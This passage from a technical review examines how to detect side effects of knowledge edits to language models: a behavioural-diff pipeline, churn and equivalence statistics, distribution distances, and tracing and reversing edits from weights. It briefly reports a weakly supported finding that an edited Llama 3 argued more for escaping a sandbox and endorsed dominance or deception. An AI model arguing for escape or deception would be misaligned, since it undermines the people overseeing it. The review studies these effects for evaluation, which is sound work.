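The human check used only 20 main questions. If the model and questions were the same for all three methods, the ratings before editing should also be about the same. For the edited questions, however, they were 3.90 for AlphaEdit, 3.75 for MEMIT and 3.05 for ROME. The gap of 0.85 between AlphaEdit and ROME is larger than the drop that Gu and colleagues attribute to AlphaEdit on any group of questions. Gu and colleagues also say that larger growth in variability goes with larger degradation, but this holds only for the final ratings. Averaged over the three groups of questions, MEMIT's ratings fell the most (0.68 points, against 0.60 for ROME and 0.43 for AlphaEdit), while ROME had the largest $\Delta U$.

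The two kinds of variability are also hard to separate with only five answers per paraphrase. The averages for two paraphrases will differ by chance even if the wording has no effect. If a single answer has variance $\sigma^2$ around its mean, the typical distance between two such averages is $\sqrt{2/5}\,\sigma \approx 0.63\sigma$, and the typical distance of an answer from its own group's average is $\sqrt{4/5}\,\sigma \approx 0.89\sigma$. A model that merely became more random would therefore score higher on both measures, although the second is supposed to reveal conflicts in its knowledge.

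A stronger objection is that $\Delta U$ can be large when a model is given a fact that conflicts with what it learned in training, even if its weights haven't changed. IKE, one of the methods tested, supplies the new fact through the prompt and changes no weights, although Gu and colleagues list it among the methods that update parameters. On Llama 3 (8B), it raised variability by 0.40, 0.79 and 0.16 on the three datasets, compared with 0.44, 0.58 and 0.47 for ROME.

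For Llama 3, part of the growth in variability may come from the instructions. Gu and colleagues told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know an answer. A model that gives this reply to all six paraphrases has almost no variability, so the relative growth will be very large once an edit makes it attempt an answer. This would fit the results on recent facts, for which ROME and MEMIT raised variability by 0.55 to 0.58 on Llama 3 but by 0.12 to 0.22 on the other two models. The paraphrases differed too, so the instruction is only one possible explanation.

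The questions are also limited to the edited fact or its subject, and sometimes draw on what the model generated about that subject before the edit. In one printed example, the edit names a brother of the nobleman Basil Hamilton, but the test question asks who plays Basil Hamilton in the television series *The Americans*, a role the model seems to have invented. More varied answers to that question would hardly count as a loss. The method also doesn't test arithmetic or translation unless someone applies it to questions on those subjects, and any increase in the variety of answers would still need to be compared with the change between two rounds of sampling from an unedited model.

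### A search for differences nobody specified

All these tests require the evaluator to choose what to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) instead uses other language models to propose differences between the original and edited models, then tests those proposals statistically.

1. They take a prompt bank, a fixed collection of prompts, and divide it into groups of related prompts. Both the original and the edited model answer the same prompts under the same settings, in at most 112 tokens.
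2. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a short description of how the two sets differ. This description is the hypothesis.
3. A cheaper model acts as judge. It sees the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 did not see in step 2. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
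4. They repeat this judgement many times (200 times per hypothesis for weight editing) and test whether answers from the original model tend to get higher scores.
5. They correct for the number of hypotheses tested, and GPT-5 summarises the themes that recur in those that pass.

The strength of a hypothesis is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the edited one. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis does not help tell the two models' answers apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

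Step 5 uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values of the 135 hypotheses from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $0.05 \times i/135$. It accepts every hypothesis up to the last one that meets its threshold. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false hypotheses among those accepted at or below 5%, so about two of 40 accepted hypotheses might be false.

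Pope and colleagues checked the pipeline by planting known differences. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to answer as, for example, a Buddhist or a person who wants power, and compared it with a copy that had no such instruction. They tried 36 personas, and in every run the pipeline described the right one in at least one group of prompts on a different theme. This is good evidence that the pipeline can find a broad change of character. But a persona in the prompt is a much larger change than subtle damage, and none of the planted changes removed an ability.

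### Ten edits and a drift towards Albania

Pope and colleagues then used ROME to write ten facts from ZsRE into Llama 3 (8B), one after another. Llama 2's benchmark scores had hardly changed after the same number of edits. The edits to Llama 3 gave new answers to questions such as where Abel Seyler and Mohammad Naseem lived when they died (Tirana, the capital of Albania, and Tajikistan, respectively).

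One of the prompt banks, Persona, contains statements that express 135 traits, such as neuroticism or a desire for a large following. The standard method is to ask the model whether it agrees with a statement and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next token. On this measure the edited model had barely changed, as the probability of the answer shifted by an average of about 0.015 per trait. But when both models wrote free answers to the same statements, an average of 41 of the 135 hypotheses passed the test. On BOLD, which consists of the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, 37 of 50 passed, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 13 of 15 did.

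Three themes recurred in the summaries. The edited model often turned a prompt into a questionnaire, with rating scales or multiple-choice options. It strayed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. According to the summary, it was also more likely to endorse dominance, harm or deception.

The drift in subject matter has the strongest support. In one group of BOLD prompts about entertainers, the original model listed film and television roles, with some errors, while the edited model described the same people as exiles, political prisoners and human-rights laureates. The hypothesis describing this drift had an AUC of 0.88 on held-out prompts from the same group, but only 0.56 on prompts from other groups. Pope and colleagues trace the drift to the edits themselves, Tirana in particular.

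Entertainers may have been hit hardest because of Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director. His key may well resemble those of actors, so a correction meant to move him to Tirana also moves them partway there. This is speculation, but one could test it by leaving out the Seyler edit, or by giving him a different city and checking whether actors drift toward that city instead.

The evidence for the supposed ethical drift is weaker. For prompts about escaping a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), the hypothesis was that the edited model more often generates talk of imprisonment and arguments for escape. Its AUC was 0.584 within the group and 0.492, no better than guessing, elsewhere. Even a validated hypothesis may be partly false, because it typically combines several differences and the judge may be relying on only one of them, such as the questionnaires. GPT-5's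 summary of themes is not tested.

An attentive editor would also have seen from the usual metrics that something was wrong with this model. Edit success rose from 0.358 to 0.983, but locality after the edits averaged only 0.803 and was 0.5 for one edit. The pipeline adds a description of the problem, in terms that no one had thought to test.

### A model has not been compared with itself

Pope and colleagues do not report running the whole pipeline on two sets of answers from the same unedited model, which is the obvious control. If that run validated more than the occasional hypothesis, the counts for edited models would mean little.

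Their closest substitute for a same-model control is a version of Llama 2 (7B) that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On Persona, none of the 135 hypotheses comparing it with the original passed, even with 400 judgements for each. So the procedure doesn't always produce spurious differences when it compares two models. But this result covers only one prompt bank and a different pair of models. Those two models also really do differ, so the result is harder to interpret than a same-model control would be.

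Control edits matched in size and location are also missing. They would help separate the effects of these ten facts from the effects of any ten ROME edits. For example, the model's questionnaires could come from the question format of the ZsRE edits, as Pope and colleagues suspect, or this base model could produce questionnaires when it is disturbed in any way.

The counts also depend on the judge. For the edited Llama 3, an average of about 29 hypotheses per bank passed across the three prompt banks when the judge was an open Qwen model, the one used for the main results. The average was 14 with Gemini as judge and 17 with GPT-5-nano. All three judges ranked the interventions in the same order, but the number of validated hypotheses should not be read as the number of things an edit broke. The count also varied between runs with the same judge. On Persona, three runs averaged 41 validated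 hypotheses, with a standard deviation of 12.

### The prompts decide what can be found

Pope and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 (8B) with a version trained on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, another language model. Like the Harry Potter model, this version was made by further training, not by weight editing as defined here. The three cases show how much the result depends on the prompt bank. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

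| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Testing the Harry Potter model on Persona revealed no side effects, but testing it on BOLD revealed some. Given the start of a sentence about an actor or a religious denomination, the original model tended to supply names and dates, while the edited model more often left a blank, wrote something generic or got a person's role wrong. The differences were mild, with no AUC above 0.644, and none of the validated hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

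The likely reason is that the two banks test different things. Persona's questions are about whether the model would say a given statement, which it can answer without recalling any particular fact. Completing BOLD's unfinished sentences mostly requires knowledge of people and institutions, which forgetting a set of books might plausibly harm. No bank is the most sensitive for every model, either. Persona gave a higher proportion of validated hypotheses than BOLD for the model trained on reasoning, and a lower one for the other two. The groups differ in size and content, so the proportions are only roughly comparable, but the reversal is large.

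Even a change that applies to every prompt may show up in only some of them. In the experiment with planted personas, the instruction to support gun rights was always present, yet only 46% of the groups on other themes produced a hypothesis that described that instruction. For opposition to LGBTQ rights, the figure was 10%, probably because the model was less likely to follow that instruction.

The statistical test can also miss differences, because it counts a hypothesis only if the hypothesis separates the models in the stated direction. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 sometimes described the difference ambiguously or backwards, and the pipeline then discarded the hypothesis even when the judge could tell the models apart. The near-zero result for the Harry Potter model on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence of no change than it seems.

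None of the three banks contains programming, translation or long documents, and answers of 112 tokens leave little room for extended reasoning. An edit could ruin the model's ability to do long division without changing any number in the table.

Evaluators can choose prompts more systematically by working outwards from the target of the edit. *RippleBench* (2025) uses Wikipedia to generate multiple-choice questions at increasing distances in meaning from a chosen topic. It was first used to test the unlearning of hazardous biology, where damage might spread from virology to a harmless related topic such as allergies. All eight unlearning methods tested reduced accuracy on topics beyond the target, and the loss shrank with distance in a pattern that differed between methods. Measuring the loss at several distances is more informative than a single locality score because it shows how far the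 damage reaches.

These methods mostly rely on further training, so the curves may not apply to ROME or AlphaEdit. It is also unclear where to start measuring distance for a weight edit. American television actors are about as far from Tirana as a topic can be, but fairly close to Abel Seyler. An evaluator should probably generate questions around both the subject of the edit and its new answer, and add some chosen by similarity in the model's own representations, which don't always match encyclopedia topics.

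### Lost abilities or changed habits?

The pipeline measures how easily a judge can tell two models apart, so a high AUC can reflect a change that isn't damage. For statements expressing narcissism, the hypothesis about the model trained on reasoning reached an AUC of 0.90, mainly because that model analysed the statements step by step, while the original agreed immediately or told anecdotes.

The edited Llama 3's questionnaires and clinical tone look like changed habits. A model that answers a remark about loneliness with a rating scale may still be able to discuss loneliness if the prompt clearly asks for that.

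The rewritten biographies are more worrying, since they contain false statements about real people, but they do not show that the model has lost the facts. Pope and colleagues sampled the answers with considerable randomness, from a prompt that only asked the model to finish a sentence. Once the edited model has written a word or two that point towards Eastern Europe, the rest of the text will tend to follow. The original model also made mistakes under these conditions, misdating films and sometimes repeating itself in loops. A direct question about an actor's profession, with a few worked examples and less randomness, might get the right answer from both models. If only the original answered correctly, that would be evidence that the edited model had lost a capability.

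The same doubt applies to the Harry Potter model. Leaving a blank where a name should go could mean that the model no longer recalls the name, or that training made it less likely to give names. Multiple-choice questions would help because they remove the option of leaving a blank. But they could miss some damage, since a model may recognise a name among four options that it can no longer produce.

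Pope and colleagues recommend using validated hypotheses to decide what to test next with targeted prompts or conventional benchmarks. Here, that would mean asking both models a few hundred questions about entertainers' careers and marking the answers. They did not run such a test on the edited Llama 3, so the Albanian biographies are, for now, evidence only of changed behaviour.

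## How small a loss can a benchmark comparison detect?

Suppose someone asks the original and the edited Llama 3 a few hundred questions about entertainers' careers. The smallest loss they can reliably detect depends on the number of questions. It also depends on how many individual answers change between the two models, which the average scores don't show.

### Churn and net change

Most of the data on this comes from compression, in which developers store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports results for a seven-billion-parameter model on 198 geography questions from MMLU, before and after compression. The percentages correspond to these counts:

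| | Compressed model correct | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model correct | 51 | 34 | 85 |
| Original model wrong | 34 | 79 | 113 |
| Total | 85 | 113 | 198 |

The net change (the difference between the two scores) is zero. The churn (the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly) is 68 out of 198, or 34%. This is an extreme case, but the pattern is common. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call such changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They tried six ways of compressing models and found that accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within about 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

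Gains roughly balance losses even though a four-option question has three wrong options. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and the next. For the chat version of Llama 2 (70B), the gap on MMLU averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily, and in their MMLU results wrong answers changed about 1.5 to 5 times as often as right ones. A wrong answer that changes has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right, so the gains roughly offset the losses.

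Churn therefore doesn't measure damage. The original model was probably close to undecided on many of the 34 lost questions. But the table would look the same if the model had lost every question about rivers and gained scattered points on other topics. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the list of questions whose results changed.

### An audit of 1,707 comparisons

Singh collected published item-by-item results for compressed models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters, which gave 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a single task. The median churn was 12.0% and the median net change was 2.2 percentage points, a ratio of about five. The median of the ratios for individual comparisons was 3.85. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

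The factor of five is partly due to the small size of the tests. About three-quarters of the comparisons come from MMLU, which Singh splits by subject, and a subject may have only one or two hundred questions. If gains and losses were equally likely, 12% churn on 100 questions would produce a median net change of 2.3 points by chance, so churn would be about five times the net change. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the same churn would produce a median net change of only 0.2 points, and the ratio would be about 60. Exact ties are also more likely in a small test.

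All this evidence comes from compression, which rounds almost every weight in a model. A single ROME edit changes one matrix and may cause far less churn, while thousands of edits may cause more.

### Identical scores after 1,000 edits

Papers on editing usually report only average scores for general ability, so readers can't calculate churn. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), for example, reports scores on five benchmarks, including MMLU and a programming test.

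The closest thing to item-by-item data on edited models comes from Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*. Anand wrote 1,000 facts into Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and then examined how it handled documents about 174 other facts. Each test combined a question with a passage that either supported the model's remembered answer or contradicted it. Anand recorded

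$$M = \log P(\text{alternative answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

for the same question and passage before and after editing.

One of the editors was a cautious form of LoRA, which trains a small low-rank correction to the weights. The model's MMLU score was 62.75% both before and after the 1,000 edits. But when the passages were false, the spread of $M$ across facts shrank by 36%, so the model distinguished less between cases. Random changes of matching size shrank it by 2%. In a deliberately hard test, the model received a correct, an outdated and a misleading document about each fact, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

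Averaging obscured much of the effect here too. In a pilot run, the mean shift in $M$ was −2.70 but the median was −6.06, because some facts moved strongly in the opposite direction.

Under the definition used here, judging conflicting documents is a capability, so the effect counts as a loss of capability. Anand says it is not one, because MMLU did not fall. A team that relied on MMLU and the editing metrics would have missed the damage. Perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0, which would have warned a team that also measured it.

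Benchmarks do catch larger losses that the editing metrics miss. In the same experiments, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits cut the MMLU score to 27.5%, close to guessing, while edit success stayed at 100%. (Anand estimated the existing keys from 20,000 samples, not the usual 100,000, which may have made AlphaEdit perform worse.)

The unchanged MMLU score also doesn't rule out a real loss, because the test was probably too small. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 1/400, so the test probably had 400 questions, of which the model answered 251 correctly each time.

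### Testing for a difference and testing for equivalence

The standard test for a difference between two models on the same questions is McNemar's. Let $b$ be the number of questions lost and $c$ the number gained. If the edit makes no difference on average, each changed question is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ coin tosses. For large counts, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows, one can use

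$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and treat a value beyond ±1.96 as significant at the 5% level. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't count.

The same drop in score is harder to detect when more answers change. If an edited model newly fails 30 of 1,000 questions and newly passes 15, its score drops by 1.5 points and $z = 2.24$, which is significant. If it newly fails 110 and newly passes 95, the score drops by the same amount, but $z$ is only 1.05, which is not significant.

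A non-significant result doesn't show that the models are equally good. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) puts the smallest difference that the test will detect 80% of the time at about $2.8\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the churn and $n$ is the number of questions. With 400 questions and 14% churn, the median in Singh's MMLU comparisons, that difference is 5.2 points. The test would miss a true loss of 3 points about two times in three.

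To show that a loss is small, an evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin $m$, the smallest difference that would count as meaningful. They then test two hypotheses, that the edited model is worse by at least $m$ and that it is better by at least $m$, and declare equivalence only if they reject both. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the net change lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

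For a tie on 400 questions, that interval is ±3.1 points if churn is 14% and ±1.8 points if it is 5%. With a margin of 2 points, Anand's LoRA model would fail at 14% churn and pass at 5%, but the paper does not report the churn. Without that figure, MEMIT's apparent loss is also uncertain. Its score fell to 60.5%, or nine fewer correct answers, but at 14% churn $z$ would be only 1.2.

An evaluator should fix the margin before seeing any results, because the choice of margin can change the conclusion. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, applied two one-sided tests to 15 pairs of conditions. Three pairs were equivalent at a margin of 5 points, and all 15 at a margin of 10.

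### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Each question gets a score $d_i$ of $-1$ if only the original model answers it correctly, $+1$ if only the edited model does, and 0 otherwise. The net change is the average score over the $n$ questions. The expected value of $d_i^2$ is the churn $p$, because $d_i^2$ is 1 when the result changed and 0 otherwise. If the true net change is zero, $p$ is also the variance of $d_i$, so the standard error of the net change is $\sqrt{p/n}$.

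The equivalence test succeeds if the observed net change is closer to zero than $m - z_1\sqrt{p/n}$, where $z_1 = 1.645$ for tests at the 5% level. Suppose the evaluator wants this to leave room for random variation of up to $z_2$ standard errors in either direction. Then $m = (z_1+z_2)\sqrt{p/n}$, and so

$$n = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,p}{m^2}$$

For MMLU, Singh takes $p = 0.14$, $m = 0.02$ and $z_2 = 0.84$, and gets 2,164 questions. This is supposed to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing, but it gives only 60%. A standard normal variable falls below 0.84 with probability 80%, but it can also fall below −0.84, and an equivalence test fails on either side. The power of the test can be written out with the normal distribution, as *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) does for drug trials. At a true difference of zero, it is

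$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{p/n}} - z_1\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Setting this to 80% leaves 10% on each side and requires $z_2 = 1.28$. The answer is then about 3,000 questions, 39% more than Singh's figure.

Singh's figure is right for the one-sided question of whether the edited model is less than 2 points *worse*. An evaluator who cares only about damage can reasonably use it.

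The correction affects two other results. Singh states that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more questions than certifying equivalence, but with the correction it takes fewer here, about 2,750 compared with 3,000. Singh also assessed 11 published claims that compressed models matched their originals, and flagged only the one for a method called GPTQ. That evaluation used 1,838 questions, which was enough at the low end of the assumed churn, where Singh's formula required 1,364, but not at the high end. The corrected formula requires about 1,890 at the low end, so the evaluation has too few questions across the whole range.

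The table shows the formulas for tests of different sizes, in percentage points.

| Questions | Loss found 80% of the time (14% churn) | Smallest margin an unchanged model passes 80% of the time (14% churn) | The same margin at 5% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 400 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 3,000 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

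These are best cases for showing equivalence, because they assume the edit did no net harm. If the edited model is really 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, the evaluator needs about 8,700 questions for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

A benchmark's difficulty affects how many questions are needed only by changing the churn. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had a median churn of 4.8% in Singh's data, so it needs only about a third as many questions as MMLU for the same margin. Comparing the models question by question also reduces the number needed. By Singh's formula, treating the two runs as unrelated samples would raise the requirement for MMLU from 2,164 questions to 7,727.

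An edit that causes little churn is much easier to check. The loss can't exceed the churn, so if 1% of answers changed between correct and wrong, the score fell by at most one percentage point. If no answers changed between correct and wrong on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the evaluator can be 95% confident that churn on questions of that kind is below 0.3%, because $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$.

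Singh proposes that developers declare a margin, run the paired test, report churn beside the net change, compare the number of questions used with the number required, and publish the result for each question. None of the 16 claims that qualified for the audit declared a margin or came with per-question results for the tasks it covered. Publishing those results would be particularly useful for edited models, because other people could look for a pattern in the questions that the model no longer answers correctly.

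### Rare abilities and long lists of skills

A large benchmark can estimate an average precisely and still miss the complete loss of one skill. The 198 geography questions make up 1.4% of MMLU. If an edit lowered a model's accuracy on them from 43% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, its overall score would fall by a quarter of a percentage point, well below what even the full benchmark can reliably detect.

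Rarer abilities may not appear in the test at all. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 exercises an ability. The chance that $n$ random prompts include at least one such prompt is $1 - 0.9999^n$. It takes about 30,000 prompts for this chance to reach 95%.

A single relevant prompt is not enough, however. If all the changes are losses, McNemar's exact test needs six of them to reach significance, since six coin flips all land the same way about 3% of the time. If the edit turns 30% of the model's answers on this kind of task from right to wrong, about 25 relevant prompts give an 80% chance of at least six losses. Someone who knows which ability to test can write those prompts in an afternoon, but someone drawing prompts at random would need about 260,000 for the same chance. Even if only 1% of the other answers changed, the six losses would be hidden among some 2,600 other changes.

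An evaluator might instead test many skills separately, but this produces more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, an undamaged model would fail about three on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{57}$, or about 95%. Dividing the 5% rate by 57 keeps the overall chance at 5% or less, but each subject then needs about 2.2 times as many questions to detect the same loss. Pope and colleagues' pipeline uses a less strict correction, which allows a small share of the reported differences to be false.

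Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. If a model must pass on every subject, one with a badly damaged subject has at most a 5% chance of passing, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. But an undamaged model with an 80% chance of passing on each subject would pass all 57 only about three times in a million. Raising its chance of passing all 57 to 80%, at a 2-point margin and 14% churn, would take about 7,200 questions per subject, or about 410,000 in total.

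### Variation that the edit did not cause

Language models often pick each token at random according to its probability, so the original model's answers will vary between runs. If it gets 20% of the questions right half the time and answers the rest consistently, two runs will differ on about 10% of all questions. An evaluator who compares one run of each model would count this variation as churn.

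*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) shows how to subtract this variation in a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The study changed the collection and ran the system twice on each version. On one dataset, answers from the two versions agreed in meaning 78.9% of the time, and about half of the remaining disagreement would be expected from repeated runs alone. The answer changed consistently for 40 questions, but exact-match scoring, which requires the precise wording of a reference answer, missed 35 of these changes because it marked all the answers from both versions wrong.

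Some noise remains even when random sampling is turned off. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that when models ran in a common 16-bit format, the two most likely tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of steps. A tiny difference in computation can break such a tie, and a different token early in an answer can change the rest of it. Felicio used a more precise output layer for the analyses where ties mattered.

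Scoring also adds errors. In one of Singh's tests, switching from one standard way of extracting the final number to another raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. The stricter rule rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. An edit that changed only how a model writes prices could therefore look like severe damage to its arithmetic.

The harm from editing also varies from one attempt to the next. When Anand applied the same 1,000 LoRA edits to another open model, Mistral-7B, in three different orders, the harm to its judgement of documents varied more than threefold. A test of a single edited model is therefore only weak evidence about the editing method, and one control edit is not enough to establish how much results ordinarily vary.

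### Measures of the whole output distribution

Benchmark scores register a change only when an answer crosses from right to wrong or back. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can measure smaller shifts. Two common measures of the distance between the original model's distribution $P$ and the edited model's distribution $Q$ over the next token $v$ are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac12\sum_v |P(v)-Q(v)|$$

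called KL divergence and total variation. Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the edited model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The favourite hasn't changed, but total variation is 0.05 and KL divergence about 0.005. Halving the shift halves the total variation but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter.

Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the most likely next token changed. (Dutta and colleagues count a flip only when an answer changes between correct and wrong.) The share of changed tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The share was also roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant of proportionality varied up to fourfold between models and texts. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond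 to different shares of changed tokens, which makes KL values hard to compare between reports that used different texts.

The relationship may not hold for edited models. Felicio attributes it to compression disturbing a model's outputs much as random noise would, and warns that fine-tuned models and adapters (small trained additions such as LoRA) need separate checks. A ROME edit is not much like random noise, because it pushes a layer's output in one chosen direction.

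Distance measures also can't show whether a change is harmful, though a large distance is a good reason to investigate. Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence and flips ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.981, and that models with many flips did worse in open-ended conversation. But Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same number of changed tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

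Anand's results include a similar case for perplexity. Random noise raised perplexity to 26.0 and cut the MMLU score to 37.25%. The cautious LoRA edits raised perplexity further, to 29.0, but left the score at 62.75%.

A ROME edit slightly changes the layer's output for almost every token, so testing for any nonzero distance would be nearly useless. An evaluator can learn more by checking whether the distance is larger than after control edits, and on which prompts. For example, a high average distance over programming prompts would be a reason to run programming tests.

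Without access to probabilities, one can still study the text that a model produces. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, rank the tokens in a model's output by how often they occur and fit the frequency of the token at rank $r$ with

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+q)^s}$$

where $q$ mainly describes the most common tokens and $s$ how quickly the frequencies fall. Across six models from different companies, $q$ ranged from 1.63 to 3.69, with a standard error of at most 0.10 for each model, so a few thousand tokens could be enough to tell the models apart.

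Those were separately trained models, and an edited model will usually be much closer to its original. The curve also doesn't depend on which token holds which rank. If an edited model wrote "Tirana" wherever the original wrote "London", and the names took the same number of tokens, the fit would be identical. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin report that a related score, which compares tokens with their usual frequency in Wikipedia, does no better than chance at finding reasoning errors expressed in normal vocabulary. A model that could no longer do long division would still write digits, so such a score could miss the damage.

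## Can an edit be recognised and undone from the weights alone?

Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones shows where an edit is, and the rank of the difference often indicates the method. A single ROME edit produces a difference of rank one. MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several matrices (five in the experiments below), and the rank of the difference in each is at most the number of facts edited, because each fact contributes one key. LoRA typically leaves low-rank differences in many layers, while compression or full retraining changes almost every weight. These signatures can overlap, since a hundred ROME edits to one matrix also produce a difference of rank up to 100. Saving the model in a 16-bit format also adds rounding errors, so a rank-one difference may be only approximately rank one.

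Restoring the original weights removes the edit and any damage it did. Someone who has only the edited weights must estimate what to remove, which may leave some of the edit or the damage in place.

### Reading the new answer out of a matrix

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues take up this harder case in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. Their methods require knowing which matrix the editor changed, and in older models the average cosine similarity between a matrix's rows can reveal this. ROME adds some multiple of the same vector to every row. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of these multiples have the same sign, so the edit pushes most rows in one direction and makes them more alike. For edits about twin cities, the average similarity in GPT-2 XL rose more than 175-fold. In Llama 3 (8B), the signs split about evenly and the similarity hardly changed.

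To find out what an edit made the model say, Youssef and colleagues collect 600 copies of the edited matrix, each with one known edit. They put each copy into the model, feed in the same five meaningless tokens every time, and train the other weights in one layer until the model outputs each copy's new answer. The adapted model can then output the new answer for a matrix whose edit it has not seen. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, it was right 99.4% of the time, and it did about as well on kinds of fact that were missing from the training set. They attribute this mainly to overfitting, because ROME makes the new answer far too probable and therefore easy to extract.

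The 600 training copies weaken the claim that the method works without the original weights. Anyone with just three singly edited copies of the same matrix could calculate the original, apart from rounding error. The difference between two copies contains only their two rank-one corrections, and comparing it with the difference between the first copy and a third isolates the first copy's correction, which can then be removed. In practice, an investigator would make the training copies by editing the original model, and so could subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to find the edit. Tracing would be more useful if a method trained on a public base model also worked on someone else's fine-tuned version, but the reported tests use copies of the same matrix.

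### Removing the largest components

Reversing an edit takes no training. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one components,

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

where the vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular to each other and have length one, as are the $v_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of each component. Youssef and colleagues suspected that a ROME correction is strong enough to dominate the largest components. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the first component and of the correction had a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 it was only 0.20, with the correction spread over several components. The method deletes the first $k$ components and keeps the rest.

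The table gives the results for single edits. A reversal counts as successful if the model then produces the same next token as the original model.

| Edit and model | New answer identified | Original next token restored | Components deleted per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 14 |
| ROME, Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2% | 62.9% | 10 |
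| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2% | 54.9% | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 74.8% | 54 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 2.8% | 64% | 2,162 |

The figures of 99% and 94% come from the oldest model and the oldest method. Tracing fails almost completely on AlphaEdit, probably because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant. The reversal figures are also the best over all values of $k$ tried, and an investigator with an unknown edit couldn't pick $k$ that way. This matters little for GPT-2 XL, since deleting a single component already restores 87%. For Llama 3 with ROME, the share restored ranges from 5% with one component deleted to 80% with fifteen.

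Matching one token is a lenient test. Llama 3 originally completed the prompt "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 70". After an AlphaEdit edit it produced "Melbourne", and after the edit was reversed it produced "the age of 88". The first and last outputs both start with "the", so the reversal counts as a success.

The matrices in Llama 3 have at most 4,096 components, so reversing AlphaEdit meant deleting the largest components, more than half of the total, in five layers. This very likely harmed more than the edit. Applying the same deletion to an unedited Llama 3 would show how much of the remaining 36% is due to the deletion.

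Deletion can also be used to test whether a matrix has been edited. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 components and counted how many different five-token continuations the model gave to a Wikipedia passage. GPT-J averaged 1.37 different continuations with unedited weights and 2.46 after a ROME edit, while Llama 3's average rose from 1.36 to 1.84. These differences suggest that the count could help detect edits, but a practical test also needs a threshold and a known false-alarm rate.

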